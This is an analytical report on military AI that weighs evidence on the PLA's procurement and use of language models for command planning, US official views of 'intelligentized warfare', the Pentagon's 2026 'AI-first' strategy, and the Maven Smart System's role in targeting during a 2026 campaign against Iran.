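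The 9,000 requests cover anything that might involve AI, including robots, virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data labelling. Even some of the requests that the researchers chose to discuss are for guarding bases, such as one for more than 1,000 cameras. The researchers did not count the requests by task, because many notices were vague or covered several tasks, so the study does not show how many concerned planning.

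The total also can't be used to measure growth. An earlier CSET study examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records. The two figures aren't comparable because the study counted agreements between buyers and sellers, while the total includes requests that may never be met.

Probasco and her co-authors say they have no information on whether the requests produced working systems, or on how well any such systems perform. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, so they think the PLA was buying prototypes and expected some to fail. This could mean that the PLA learns quickly, or that it has bought many cheap trials and little else. It would have published the same notices in either case, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

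The sample could also understate Chinese progress, because it leaves out classified programmes. It is difficult to check, since the notices are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to individual documents, though they invite readers to contact them. The researchers also acknowledge that translation adds some ambiguity. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" (目标检测) is also the ordinary term for finding objects in an image, so a request for software that spots satellites can look like a plan to shoot them down.

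Press accounts are less careful. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same three researchers, says the documents reveal a military "developing" drone swarms that find, track and attack targets by themselves. But a procurement request for such a swarm shows only that some unit wants one.

### Commercial language models in military use

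The PLA does not have to build its own language models, because several Chinese companies release theirs with open weights. They publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. A military can run such a model on a closed network without sending secret information outside, and the company need not know who is using it.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a separate article by McFaul and Bresnick from April 2026, reports PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, extracting key facts, answering questions, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Most of this is the clerical work of an intelligence office. More ambitious requests included one for a system using DeepSeek to command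 a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a cyber training range that would link to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".

McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" these models, but near the end they acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The second statement fits the evidence better. They argue for tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, and their case is stronger if the models are already in service.

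In one Chinese research paper, Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) use DeepSeek-V3 as the core of a program for planning battlefield tasks. The program makes an overall plan, then reassesses and updates the tasks over time. A separate memory helps the model work out what a new question refers to. They report that the model plans and follows instructions well, but within a framework they designed themselves.

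In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that answers questions about command. In one example, a user asks how a commander reaches a decision, and the model replies that he analyses the enemy, judges the situation and draws up a plan. That answer could be found in a textbook, and it does not show that the model could carry out these steps. The journal received the paper in November 2024 and published it in March 2026, so a paper dated 2026 may describe technology that is nearly two years old.

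Another use is to pick out names and terms from large amounts of text, such as the ships and places in foreign news reports. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes how a small general-purpose model can learn to do this with only some extra training and access to expert knowledge. The English abstract describes the work as military intelligence, while the Chinese abstract mentions only open-source information, so a reader who saw only one of them could easily misjudge how military the project was.

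Some papers report no tests. For example, Lei, Wu and Wang (2026), one of whom belongs to a PLA unit in Urumqi, survey models that handle images and sound as well as text, and discuss how five of them might be used in future combat. Their paper is evidence of interest in these models but not of capability.

### The "digital chief of staff"

The most widely reported Chinese claim about AI in command comes from the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution. In March 2026 a team led by Bo Huang published a paper in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* about an AI assistant for the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Some press reports called the assistant a "digital chief of staff".

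CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), one of the fuller accounts, describes an assistant that combines a language model with live battlefield data. It sorts incoming reports and shows the commander the most serious dangers and what information is still missing. The team tested it in a simulated landing with five military experts, who had an average of 12 years' service and experience in amphibious warfare research. The command team acted 43 per cent faster than before, and under simulated jamming the software recalled vital information with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

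Other outlets reported the result differently. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* credits its figures to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Ean Libya, a Libyan news site, makes stronger claims, and the aggregator 1001rss carries a headline saying that the system "outsmarts everyone".

| Account | What was 43 per cent faster | Status of the system |
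|---|---|---|
| CW Pakistan | The command team, compared with "before" | "Reportedly deployed", inside a platform that can support a battalion |
| The Defense Post | The AI, compared with experienced commanders | In testing |
| Ean Libya | The AI, compared with officers with up to 12 years' field experience | In practical use in battalions |

These are different results. If the command team became faster, officers were using the software as an aid, but if the AI was faster than the officers, they were competing against it. CW Pakistan mixes the two, since it also describes the AI as "pitted" against the five experts. As the account was repeated, an average of 12 years became a maximum, and research on amphibious warfare became experience in the field.

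Even the 43 per cent figure is ambiguous. A decision that used to take 10 minutes would now take 5.7 minutes if the software cut the time by 43 per cent, but about 7 minutes if it raised the speed by 43 per cent.

Five officers are also too few to measure such an effect precisely. If each officer ran the landing once with the software and once without, and the software made no difference, at least four of the five would still be faster with it about 19 times in 100 by chance. All five would be faster only about 3 times in 100, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Even then, the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 43 per cent, and a single scenario cannot show whether it would carry over to a battle in a city. If the officers ran the landing without the software first, practice alone would have made them faster the second time.

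Speed is also only part of what a commander needs. CW Pakistan gives no figures on whether the landing succeeded more often or with fewer deaths when the software helped. The result under jamming is limited too, because jamming mainly stops new reports from arriving, and software that stores old reports perfectly may still show the commander where a tank was an hour ago.

The test supports the claim that a Chinese military laboratory has built a prototype that may help a small staff work through reports faster in one simulated landing. It does not show that PLA battalions have the system or that it commands better than officers do.

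An earlier case was also less dramatic than its headline. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reported in 2024 on a program at a college of the PLA's National Defense University that had supreme command of the forces in large computer war games. Its designers gave it a human commander's experience, personality and flaws, and confined it to the laboratory. Such a program is useful for training and research, but nobody had put this one in charge of real troops.

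Baidu, the Chinese internet company, was at the centre of a similar misunderstanding in January 2024. The same newspaper reported that PLA researchers had linked an experimental military system to the company's chatbot, Ernie. Baidu's share price fell sharply. The company denied having any partnership with the researchers, and said that if they had used Ernie, it was the version open to the public. Both accounts could be largely true, because the reported link could have been researchers typing questions into the public chatbot, which requires no agreement with Baidu. The research could still matter, since an army can benefit from a commercial model without the company's help.

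### What Chinese experts say is missing

Official ambition has kept growing. In August 2026 *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, carried two articles on AI and command, summarised by InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA must collect huge quantities of combat data and use them to display the situation in real time. He wrote that algorithms should then produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions as events unfold. In the second article, researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more cautious approach, in which software helps commanders process information and develop their own plans.

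These are proposals, and proposals often show what a military lacks. For example, a general who writes that the PLA must gather combat data is probably not satisfied with the data it has.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Civilian academics and people whose affiliation was unknown wrote most of the rest. The writers were hopeful about AI in general but doubted that China could yet build several of the technologies it needed. Many also feared that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war.

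Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness. If an engineer urged the PLA to develop better sensors, Bresnick took this as evidence that its sensors were not good enough. This approach is sensible, but it may exaggerate the problems, since engineers everywhere recommend more work in their own field. He also warns that the authors he read may not have known about the PLA's latest or most secret systems.

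The obstacles he found were poor data, a lack of high-end sensors, insecure networks, weak testing and AI that officers could not trust. All the articles predate the wide use of chatbots, so some of these obstacles may have become smaller since.

The shortage of data has eased for text, but much less for other kinds of data. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of public writing, so a military team needs fewer labelled examples to adapt it. That doesn't help much with submarine sounds or radar signals, which are not on the internet. According to The Decoder's account of the *Foreign Affairs* article, the PLA still lacks data such as classified images of military equipment and the signatures of radars and weapons. The procurement notices show the PLA trying to fill part of the gap at sea, with requests to record ordinary ocean noise, so that submarines are easier to pick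 out from it, and to map water temperature and saltiness.

There is more evidence of effort than of success in sensors and networks. PLA units have asked for software to sharpen weak sensor signals, combine data from satellites and drones, and keep soldiers connected when some links fail. The PLA's 2024 reorganisation created a separate branch for networks. None of this shows whether the links would survive a war with the United States, which would try hard to cut them.

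Testing may have become harder, because a language model's plans are harder to check than a classifier's labels. The short deadlines in the procurement notices also leave little time for thorough trials before delivery. Such deadlines make sense for prototypes, which are built to find out what works, but would be risky for software that a commander relied on in battle.

Computer chips are another constraint, because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research on radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run the models in that request, the larger of which fits on two or three.

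The chip restrictions therefore affect the PLA mostly through the companies that train the models. Once a company publishes the weights of a good model, a laboratory can run it with modest equipment. Access to chips may also be improving. In December 2025 the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under licence, and some Chinese companies have moved part of their work to domestic chips. Demand for Nvidia's advanced chips continues, however. InternetUA reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain them.

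Of these obstacles, the PLA has made the clearest progress on general-purpose software, which it gets from civilian companies. Those companies cannot supply realistic military data or proof that a system works in combat.

### How near is a "command brain"?

Xu Chunlei and colleagues propose a "command brain" that would share decisions with the commander, a much larger role than sorting reports or drafting orders. Researchers disagree about how close the PLA is to having one, partly because they are not all judging the same thing.

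Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, gives one of the more favorable assessments of China's progress. She describes the PLA as poised to use advanced and highly resilient command information systems, and able to exploit weaknesses in those of the United States and NATO. But such systems chiefly carry and combine information, so a military could have excellent ones and still leave all its planning to people.

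NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says PLA researchers foresee AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development. It calls that prospect distant, while unmanned systems are already visible. It adds that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI because they lack reliable access to the information. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) raises the possibility that the PLA expects too much of the technology.

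The CSET researchers put less weight on any single breakthrough. According to The Decoder's summary, they expect small gains from many quick experiments to add up, even if individual systems fail. If they are right, the PLA could become much better at planning without ever building a command brain, so its rivals would be unwise to wait for one as a warning sign.

It is also unclear whether the PLA wants AI to replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) notes that *PLA Daily* has promised for years that this will not happen, but he thinks the promise may no longer hold. Zhu's call to automate decisions in real time fits Lim's suspicion, but the other article in the same journal leaves planning with the commander.

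The hardest technical problem may be finding data to train a command brain. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat records of its own to use. According to NBR, the PLA could use AI-enabled simulations both to train its inexperienced forces and to generate data for an eventual command brain. But the designers of a simulated war over Taiwan have to guess how American commanders would behave, whereas AlphaGo's designers could rely on fixed rules. A program that practised in the simulation a million times would become very good at beating commanders who behave as its designers guessed, but real commanders might behave differently.

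## Why do US officials treat intelligentized warfare as a threat?

US officials worry about intelligentized warfare mainly because of Taiwan. If the PLA could find targets and issue orders much faster than American headquarters, it might seize or seal off the island before US forces could do much about it. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military is the fullest public record of this worry. The law requires both a classified and an unclassified version, so the public can read only part of what Congress receives.

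### The term in the Pentagon's China reports

The Pentagon used the term once in its 2019 report, in a section on cooperation between China's civilian and military industries. A year later it discussed the idea at much greater length, according to C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new intelligentized approach to warfare, says Pentagon* (2020). The department wrote that Chinese leaders expected AI, cloud computing and unmanned systems to transform war, and that armies would have to combine information and decide more quickly. It also described obstacles for the PLA, which would need large amounts of good data on foreign militaries and would find it hard to recruit and keep people who understood the new systems. Giving lower-level units more authority might also clash with the PLA's habit of commanding from the centre.

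The following year's edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021), reported that the party had announced a goal for 2027. According to the department's summary, the party aimed only to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. But the preface describes the goal as networking the PLA's forces for "intelligentized" warfare, so someone who read just the preface could easily conclude that China had set itself a deadline for intelligentized war. The preface also says that the goals, "if realized", could give Beijing more credible options against Taiwan, though a hurried reader may miss that condition.

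The December 2024 edition of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* again noted China's pursuit of intelligentized warfare, Defense One reported, and SpaceNews found a new emphasis on satellites and AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* quotes a passage from the report that treats generative AI as a propaganda tool. PLA researchers had complained of too few staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing fakes, and the new models might make up for the shortage. The report's chapter on special forces says that in 2019, PLA special-operations brigades had trouble maintaining voice contact over radios with limited bandwidth, and conventional brigades had similar trouble with command. The example was already five years old, but an army needs reliable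 communications before it can use networked AI.

The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, came out on 23 December 2025. It states that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. It adds that the PLA is "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for this and kept experimenting throughout 2024.

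The evidence behind these sentences is mostly about inputs, such as investment and research. The department lists the fields in which China invested, including intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and unmanned systems, and describes the conferences, funding programmes and state laboratories through which civilian researchers support the PLA. It says Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024, while China stayed behind the West in the most advanced AI chips. It also describes the PLA's "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would process large amounts of information quickly so that commanders could find and attack weak points in US forces. In the section on emerging technology, the department does not identify any AI command system in service, any unit that uses one or any test result.

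The department reports that China has more than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence, and that about 2,771 PLA aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2024, but it gives no comparable figure for AI in headquarters. The report's format may partly explain this. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) notes that this edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out general background. The absence of the 2020 doubts about data and personnel therefore doesn't show that the department has dropped them.

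The 2025 edition supplies some of the evidence missing from Chinese theory about the cognitive domain. According to the Department of Defense, the duties of the PLA's Cyberspace Force include psychological and influence operations. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, the department also says that during the exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, China used accounts impersonating Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's strength and spread doubt about American and Japanese help. The passage doesn't mention AI, and people could have done all of this by hand.

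Summaries of the report can overstate its findings. *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the department's findings highlight a Chinese military "increasing its reliance" on AI. The department does say that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises. But using AI in experiments and exercises does not amount to reliance, which would mean that Chinese commanders could no longer easily do without the software.

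### The argument from speed

US officials rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but it is fairly clear. They hold that AI shortens the time a military needs to decide, and that the side that decides sooner tends to win engagements. Because China is adopting AI at scale, they believe the United States must adopt it fast too. If the United States fell behind, they reason, Beijing would have less reason to fear an American response over Taiwan.

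The claim that AI shortens decision time has the best support. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, told lawmakers that AI tools quickly lowered the classification of secret intelligence during the Iran conflict, so drone operators in the field could see it sooner (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*). This modest use is believable because the operators had been waiting for someone to process a document.

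But saving time on one task may not save much overall. Suppose a headquarters needs ten hours to strike a target after first spotting it: four to sort the intelligence, three to get approval and three to bring an aircraft within range. Software that sorts the intelligence in a minute cuts the total to about six hours, and making that software ten times faster would then save almost nothing. An official could reply that the military should therefore redesign the whole process around AI, as Secretary Hegseth has ordered. In this example, that would mean moving the aircraft closer or spending less time on approval, the step where someone might catch a mistake.

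Whether faster decisions win engagements depends on what the enemy is doing. If a missile launcher stays in the open for 30 minutes, a force that needs 40 minutes to strike will miss it, and a force that needs 25 will hit it. Cutting the time to 10 minutes brings no further benefit against that launcher. The best argument for more speed is that the enemy adapts. Once its crews learn to hide within 15 minutes, only the force that can strike in 10 will hit them, so officers who think about missile duels see no natural point at which to stop speeding up.

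Speed would matter less in a blockade, which the Department of Defense lists among China's possible options against Taiwan, alongside missile strikes and, most dangerously, an invasion. A blockade could last for months, and the hardest decisions would be political ones about whether to escort merchant ships and whether to fire on a Chinese coastguard vessel. Presidents and their advisers would have hours or days to make them, so a plan produced in seconds would help little, though seconds could still decide a single clash at sea. The argument from speed is strong for air defence and for hunting mobile targets, but much weaker for the decisions that would shape the whole war.

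Whether China is adopting AI at scale depends on what "adopting" means. Probasco and colleagues found thousands of procurement requests, which show demand but not working systems. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, compiled more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA affiliations, along with officers' public statements and press reports. This extends the evidence into the period of chatbots, but most of it is still what Chinese authors wrote. US officials also read classified intelligence, which may contain the proof that the public record lacks. That possibility is a reason for outsiders to be less sure of their doubts, but not to accept the claim, because they can't check the intelligence.

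Deterrence means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. The Department of Defense writes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In congressional testimony, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, James Adams, said Chinese leaders were still unsure whether their forces were ready for a large operation against Taiwan, especially if the United States and its allies intervened. He judged that the risks and costs of forced unification probably still outweighed the benefits for Beijing. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, summarised his testimony from an account in The Washington Times.

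That summary covers missiles, warheads, cyber operations and space, and doesn't mention AI. Adams counted 3,450 PLA missiles of various ranges, including 550 of a type that can hit either bases on land or aircraft carriers. A small American lag in planning software seems minor by comparison. The strongest reply is that deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders think will happen, and their own theorists tell them that the more intelligent force wins. If those leaders came to believe they were ahead in AI, they might take a risk they would otherwise avoid, even if they were wrong. By this reasoning, Washington needs a force that Beijing believes will work, and well-publicised failures of hastily fielded software would damage that belief.

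A reader who accepts every step so far can still question the conclusion, because the meaning of "fast" has changed. The early steps are about deciding quickly in battle, while the conclusion is about buying and issuing software quickly in peacetime. A military could take two years to test a tool that then saves hours in every operation, or it could take a month to issue one that slows everyone down because nobody trusts its output. Learning connects the two kinds of speed, because officers learn what a tool is good for by using it, and commercial models improve so quickly that a slow buyer always has an old one. This is a good argument for early experiments, but a weaker one for making a headquarters depend on the tool before anyone has measured how often it fails.

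### Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy

The department turned this argument into an order on 9 January 2026. It issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that day, and Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth directs the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He says that adding AI to existing work is not enough, and that staffs should rebuild each procedure the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed when they created it.

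The memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Agent Network, the one most relevant to military planning, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for managing battles and supporting decisions. It covers work from planning a campaign to completing a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is to build better simulations so that US forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month, and its intended users had six months to give a first demonstration.

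Several of the rules are meant to speed up adoption. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. On a plain reading, this would include the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which is policy, not law. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

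Hegseth addresses the danger of imperfect systems in one sentence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, but the memorandum doesn't define the term or estimate either risk. The sentence applies equally to a chatbot that drafts travel forms and to an agent that helps choose targets. The balance of risks is surely different in the two cases, because a clerk can correct a form, but a targeting mistake may not be corrected until after the strike.

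In another passage, Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In wartime, waiting does immediate harm, because soldiers die for lack of a tool that already exists. In peacetime, the department can use the time for tests, but war might begin before the tool is ready. Hegseth's position makes most sense if a war over Taiwan could come within a year or two. The memorandum contains no such forecast, and its public text never mentions China, although it refers to adversaries, a race and an "AI arms race".

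It is also unclear what Hegseth wants done about testing. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed, which could mean that testing is itself a blocker or that something is holding up the testers. The memorandum calls for measures of how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. The measure of mission effects could include errors if the officials who design it choose to count them, but speed is easier to measure, and the monthly reports will focus on it.

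Hegseth writes in the memorandum that the US military must "build on its lead". He lists its advantages as computing power, private capital, and data from two decades of operations that no other military can copy. Those operations were mostly against insurgents, so the data may be a poor guide to a war with the Chinese navy. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, thinks the department has historically deployed too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an article by Annett and Giordano for the US National Defense University. Michael and Hegseth can both be right, because American companies can lead the world in AI while the Pentagon makes poor use of them.

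### Aspiration, capability and the security dilemma

One of the two main complaints from critics of the official view is that US officials mistake Chinese hopes for Chinese abilities. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, makes this complaint harshly in *Inside the China Military Power Report* (2020), a commentary on the 2020 report. Li calls the series typically full of "unfounded speculation and smears", drawn from the internet, and complains that it has nonetheless shaped how Americans assess the Chinese military. Li has an obvious interest in playing down the threat, and the charge is too broad, since the 2020 edition listed the PLA's problems with data, people and centralised command. It is more defensible to say that the department's qualifiers, such as "if realized" and "still developing", tend to disappear when its findings are repeated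 in prefaces, headlines and think-tank summaries.

The other complaint is that each side's preparations justify the other's, which political scientists call a security dilemma. One country arms because it feels unsafe. Its rival can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, although neither may have wanted a fight.

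The Department of Defense documents one such loop, apparently without meaning to. US strategy documents call China the "pacing" threat, the rival against which US forces measure themselves. In response, PLA researchers have argued that China's secret strategic guidelines must answer the 2022 US defence strategy. The department then reports to Congress that the revised guidelines seem to focus squarely on the United States. It notes that Chinese writers avoid reflecting on their own country's actions, but doesn't apply the same scrutiny to American actions. The Chinese government similarly cited American technology as a reason to modernize in its 2019 white paper.

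Defense One's *China Rapidly Increasing Nuclear, Naval, and Next-Gen Tech, Pentagon Warns* (2020) observed that the US and Chinese militaries were already moving in similar directions, including on AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for its own workforce and reported China's progress on language models as a military concern. National Herald reports that President Trump shelved a planned executive order on AI after voicing concern that more regulation could weaken the American lead over rivals such as China.

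Software makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to observe. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but those photographs cannot show whether a headquarters uses AI to sort mail or to choose targets. Each side therefore has to guess how the other uses AI, and officers whose job is to prepare for the worst will assume the more threatening use.

Official language can add to the difficulty. In the preface to the December 2025 report, the department says it does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and promises wider contact between the two militaries. Seventeen days later, Hegseth signed a strategy whose first heading calls for "Military AI Dominance". A PLA planner has little reason to rely on a distinction between dominating a technology and dominating a country, though an American reader may see one.

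The security dilemma explains rivalry best when both sides mainly want to be safe. US officials can reply that Taiwan is different. If Beijing is preparing to take the island by force, American restraint would not reassure it and might only make the attack easier. Officials answer the complaint that they mistake China's hopes for abilities by arguing that proof would come too late. The first clear evidence that a Chinese command system works might be its success in a war, when the United States would have no time to organise its data, train its staffs or find out which tools fail.

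China's nuclear build-up gives US officials some reason to act before the evidence is complete. In 2021 the Department of Defense admitted that China was expanding its arsenal faster than it had projected a year earlier, and forecast at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to UNIAN, US intelligence now estimates that China has more than 600 and will add about 400 over the next five years, which is close to the revised forecast. Anyone who dismissed the programme as mere ambition in 2020 would have been wrong. But China had built warheads before, whereas no country has yet built an AI that can command a campaign, so the ambition to build one is weaker evidence of what will exist in 2030.

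The officials' case for treating intelligentized warfare as a threat is a stronger argument for preparing than for handing lethal decisions to software early. Cleaning up data, training officers and running trials all take years, and they remain useful even if China makes less progress than expected. A military that has prepared well can give the software a larger role later, once it knows how the software behaves.

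### Caution from inside the US military

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has taken a more cautious position than the one in the memorandum. His troops would use these systems in combat, where they carry out raids and strikes, often close to civilians. At a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, in 2026, he said that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force, National Herald reports. He did not oppose adopting AI and expects that it could help identify targets in future, but he said the people operating it must remain confident that force will fall only where they intend.

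Others in his command described a limited role for the technology. Melissa Johnson, who handles acquisition, said it should relieve operators of mundane work and improve their judgement without replacing it. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman spoke of automating routine tasks. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article instead prioritized tools that help troops identify and process targets more quickly. Helen Toner of CSET said commanders tend to be wary because, although they want to strike at scale, they also want to avoid hitting civilians, their own side or the wrong target.

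The Pentagon has been less patient with caution from a supplier. Hegseth ordered in his memorandum that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to unrestricted government use, including in fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department ended Anthropic's $200 million contract and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, claiming unlawful retaliation. Bradley's concern resembles part of Anthropic's, but he raised it as a commander responsible for the results, so it is harder to dismiss as a company's attempt to set military policy.

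His condition is also hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule. Operators gain confidence in a tool by learning where it goes wrong, such as confusing ambulances with troop carriers at dusk. If a new model arrives a month after its release, they have to check whether it still has that weakness and whether it has new ones. It may be better on average and still fail in situations that the old model handled safely.

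## How much do US forces already rely on AI in planning and targeting?

US forces have already fought one large air campaign using AI in their targeting process. Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning program made by the American company Palantir. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. There is much less public evidence on whether those people could still do their work if Maven failed.

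### How Maven handles a target

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description of the current system. It is based on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

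Maven first gathers data, which can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, and puts it on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Classifiers then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, when a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, sends the order and watches the result on live surveillance feeds.

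A person therefore decides whether the label is right and whether to strike. The choice of weapon is fairly easy to check because the figures are on the screen. Labels are harder to check because, although an analyst can reject a wrong box, no box appears if the classifier fails to detect a missile launcher.

Maven also covers only part of the work behind a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that intelligence staff keep a list of places not to hit, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each option. Staff can compile much of the target database before a war, so a high number of strikes on the first day doesn't show that software found the targets that day.

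Palantir later added language models through software it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, where no other leading AI company had yet put its models. Palantir's documents describe tools that let officers ask questions about files they upload and build assistants for particular tasks without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite images, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. These uses extend Maven from labelling objects to forecasting what people will do, and errors in those forecasts are much harder to measure.

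Sources disagree about how much the language models contribute. Defense One calls Claude an add-on because Maven was already combining data and assessing bomb damage before Claude was added. By its account, Claude helps operators use the parts of Maven that recommend targets but doesn't recommend targets itself. An anonymous official in Manson's book says language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both accounts could be right if operators had been spending most of their time moving between tools and reading reports. But the official's figure comes with no explanation of how it was calculated, so outsiders can't check it.

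### What happened in Operation Epic Fury

Officials have confirmed Maven's role in general terms. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials as saying the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples when Breaking Defense asked for them for *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Al-Monitor (2026) got no comment from the Pentagon or Palantir on how well Maven had performed.

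The evidence for Claude's role in the targeting comes from press accounts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites The Washington Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command also reported striking 1,000 targets on the opening day, according to Vision of Humanity, but that figure is not evidence of which AI model, if any, helped choose them.

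In a sworn statement to a federal court in Mississippi, Stanley named a different model, saying that Maven runs a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, and as praising the efficiency that Grok made possible. Common Dreams credits those strikes to Grok itself. According to Spill, the statement doesn't say when Grok was used, and the government filed it in support of xAI, which is fighting a lawsuit over its gas turbines. Officials therefore had a reason to stress how much the military needs the company.

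CSIS, by contrast, says Anthropic has powered Maven's language-model features "to date". The two companies' models may have run in Maven at different times or for different tasks. The public evidence is enough to conclude that Maven supported the campaign and contained language models, but not that any particular model selected a given target.

| Reported figure | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
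|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets struck on the first day | Central Command, according to Vision of Humanity | How many were on lists drawn up before the war |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn statement | Which 96 hours, and what Grok did |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | CSIS, according to Al-Monitor | How much of the pace was due to Maven |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley | How many the software found first |
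| 5,000 targets in a single day | Manson's book, according to Kane and Chaudhry | Whether any force could strike that many |

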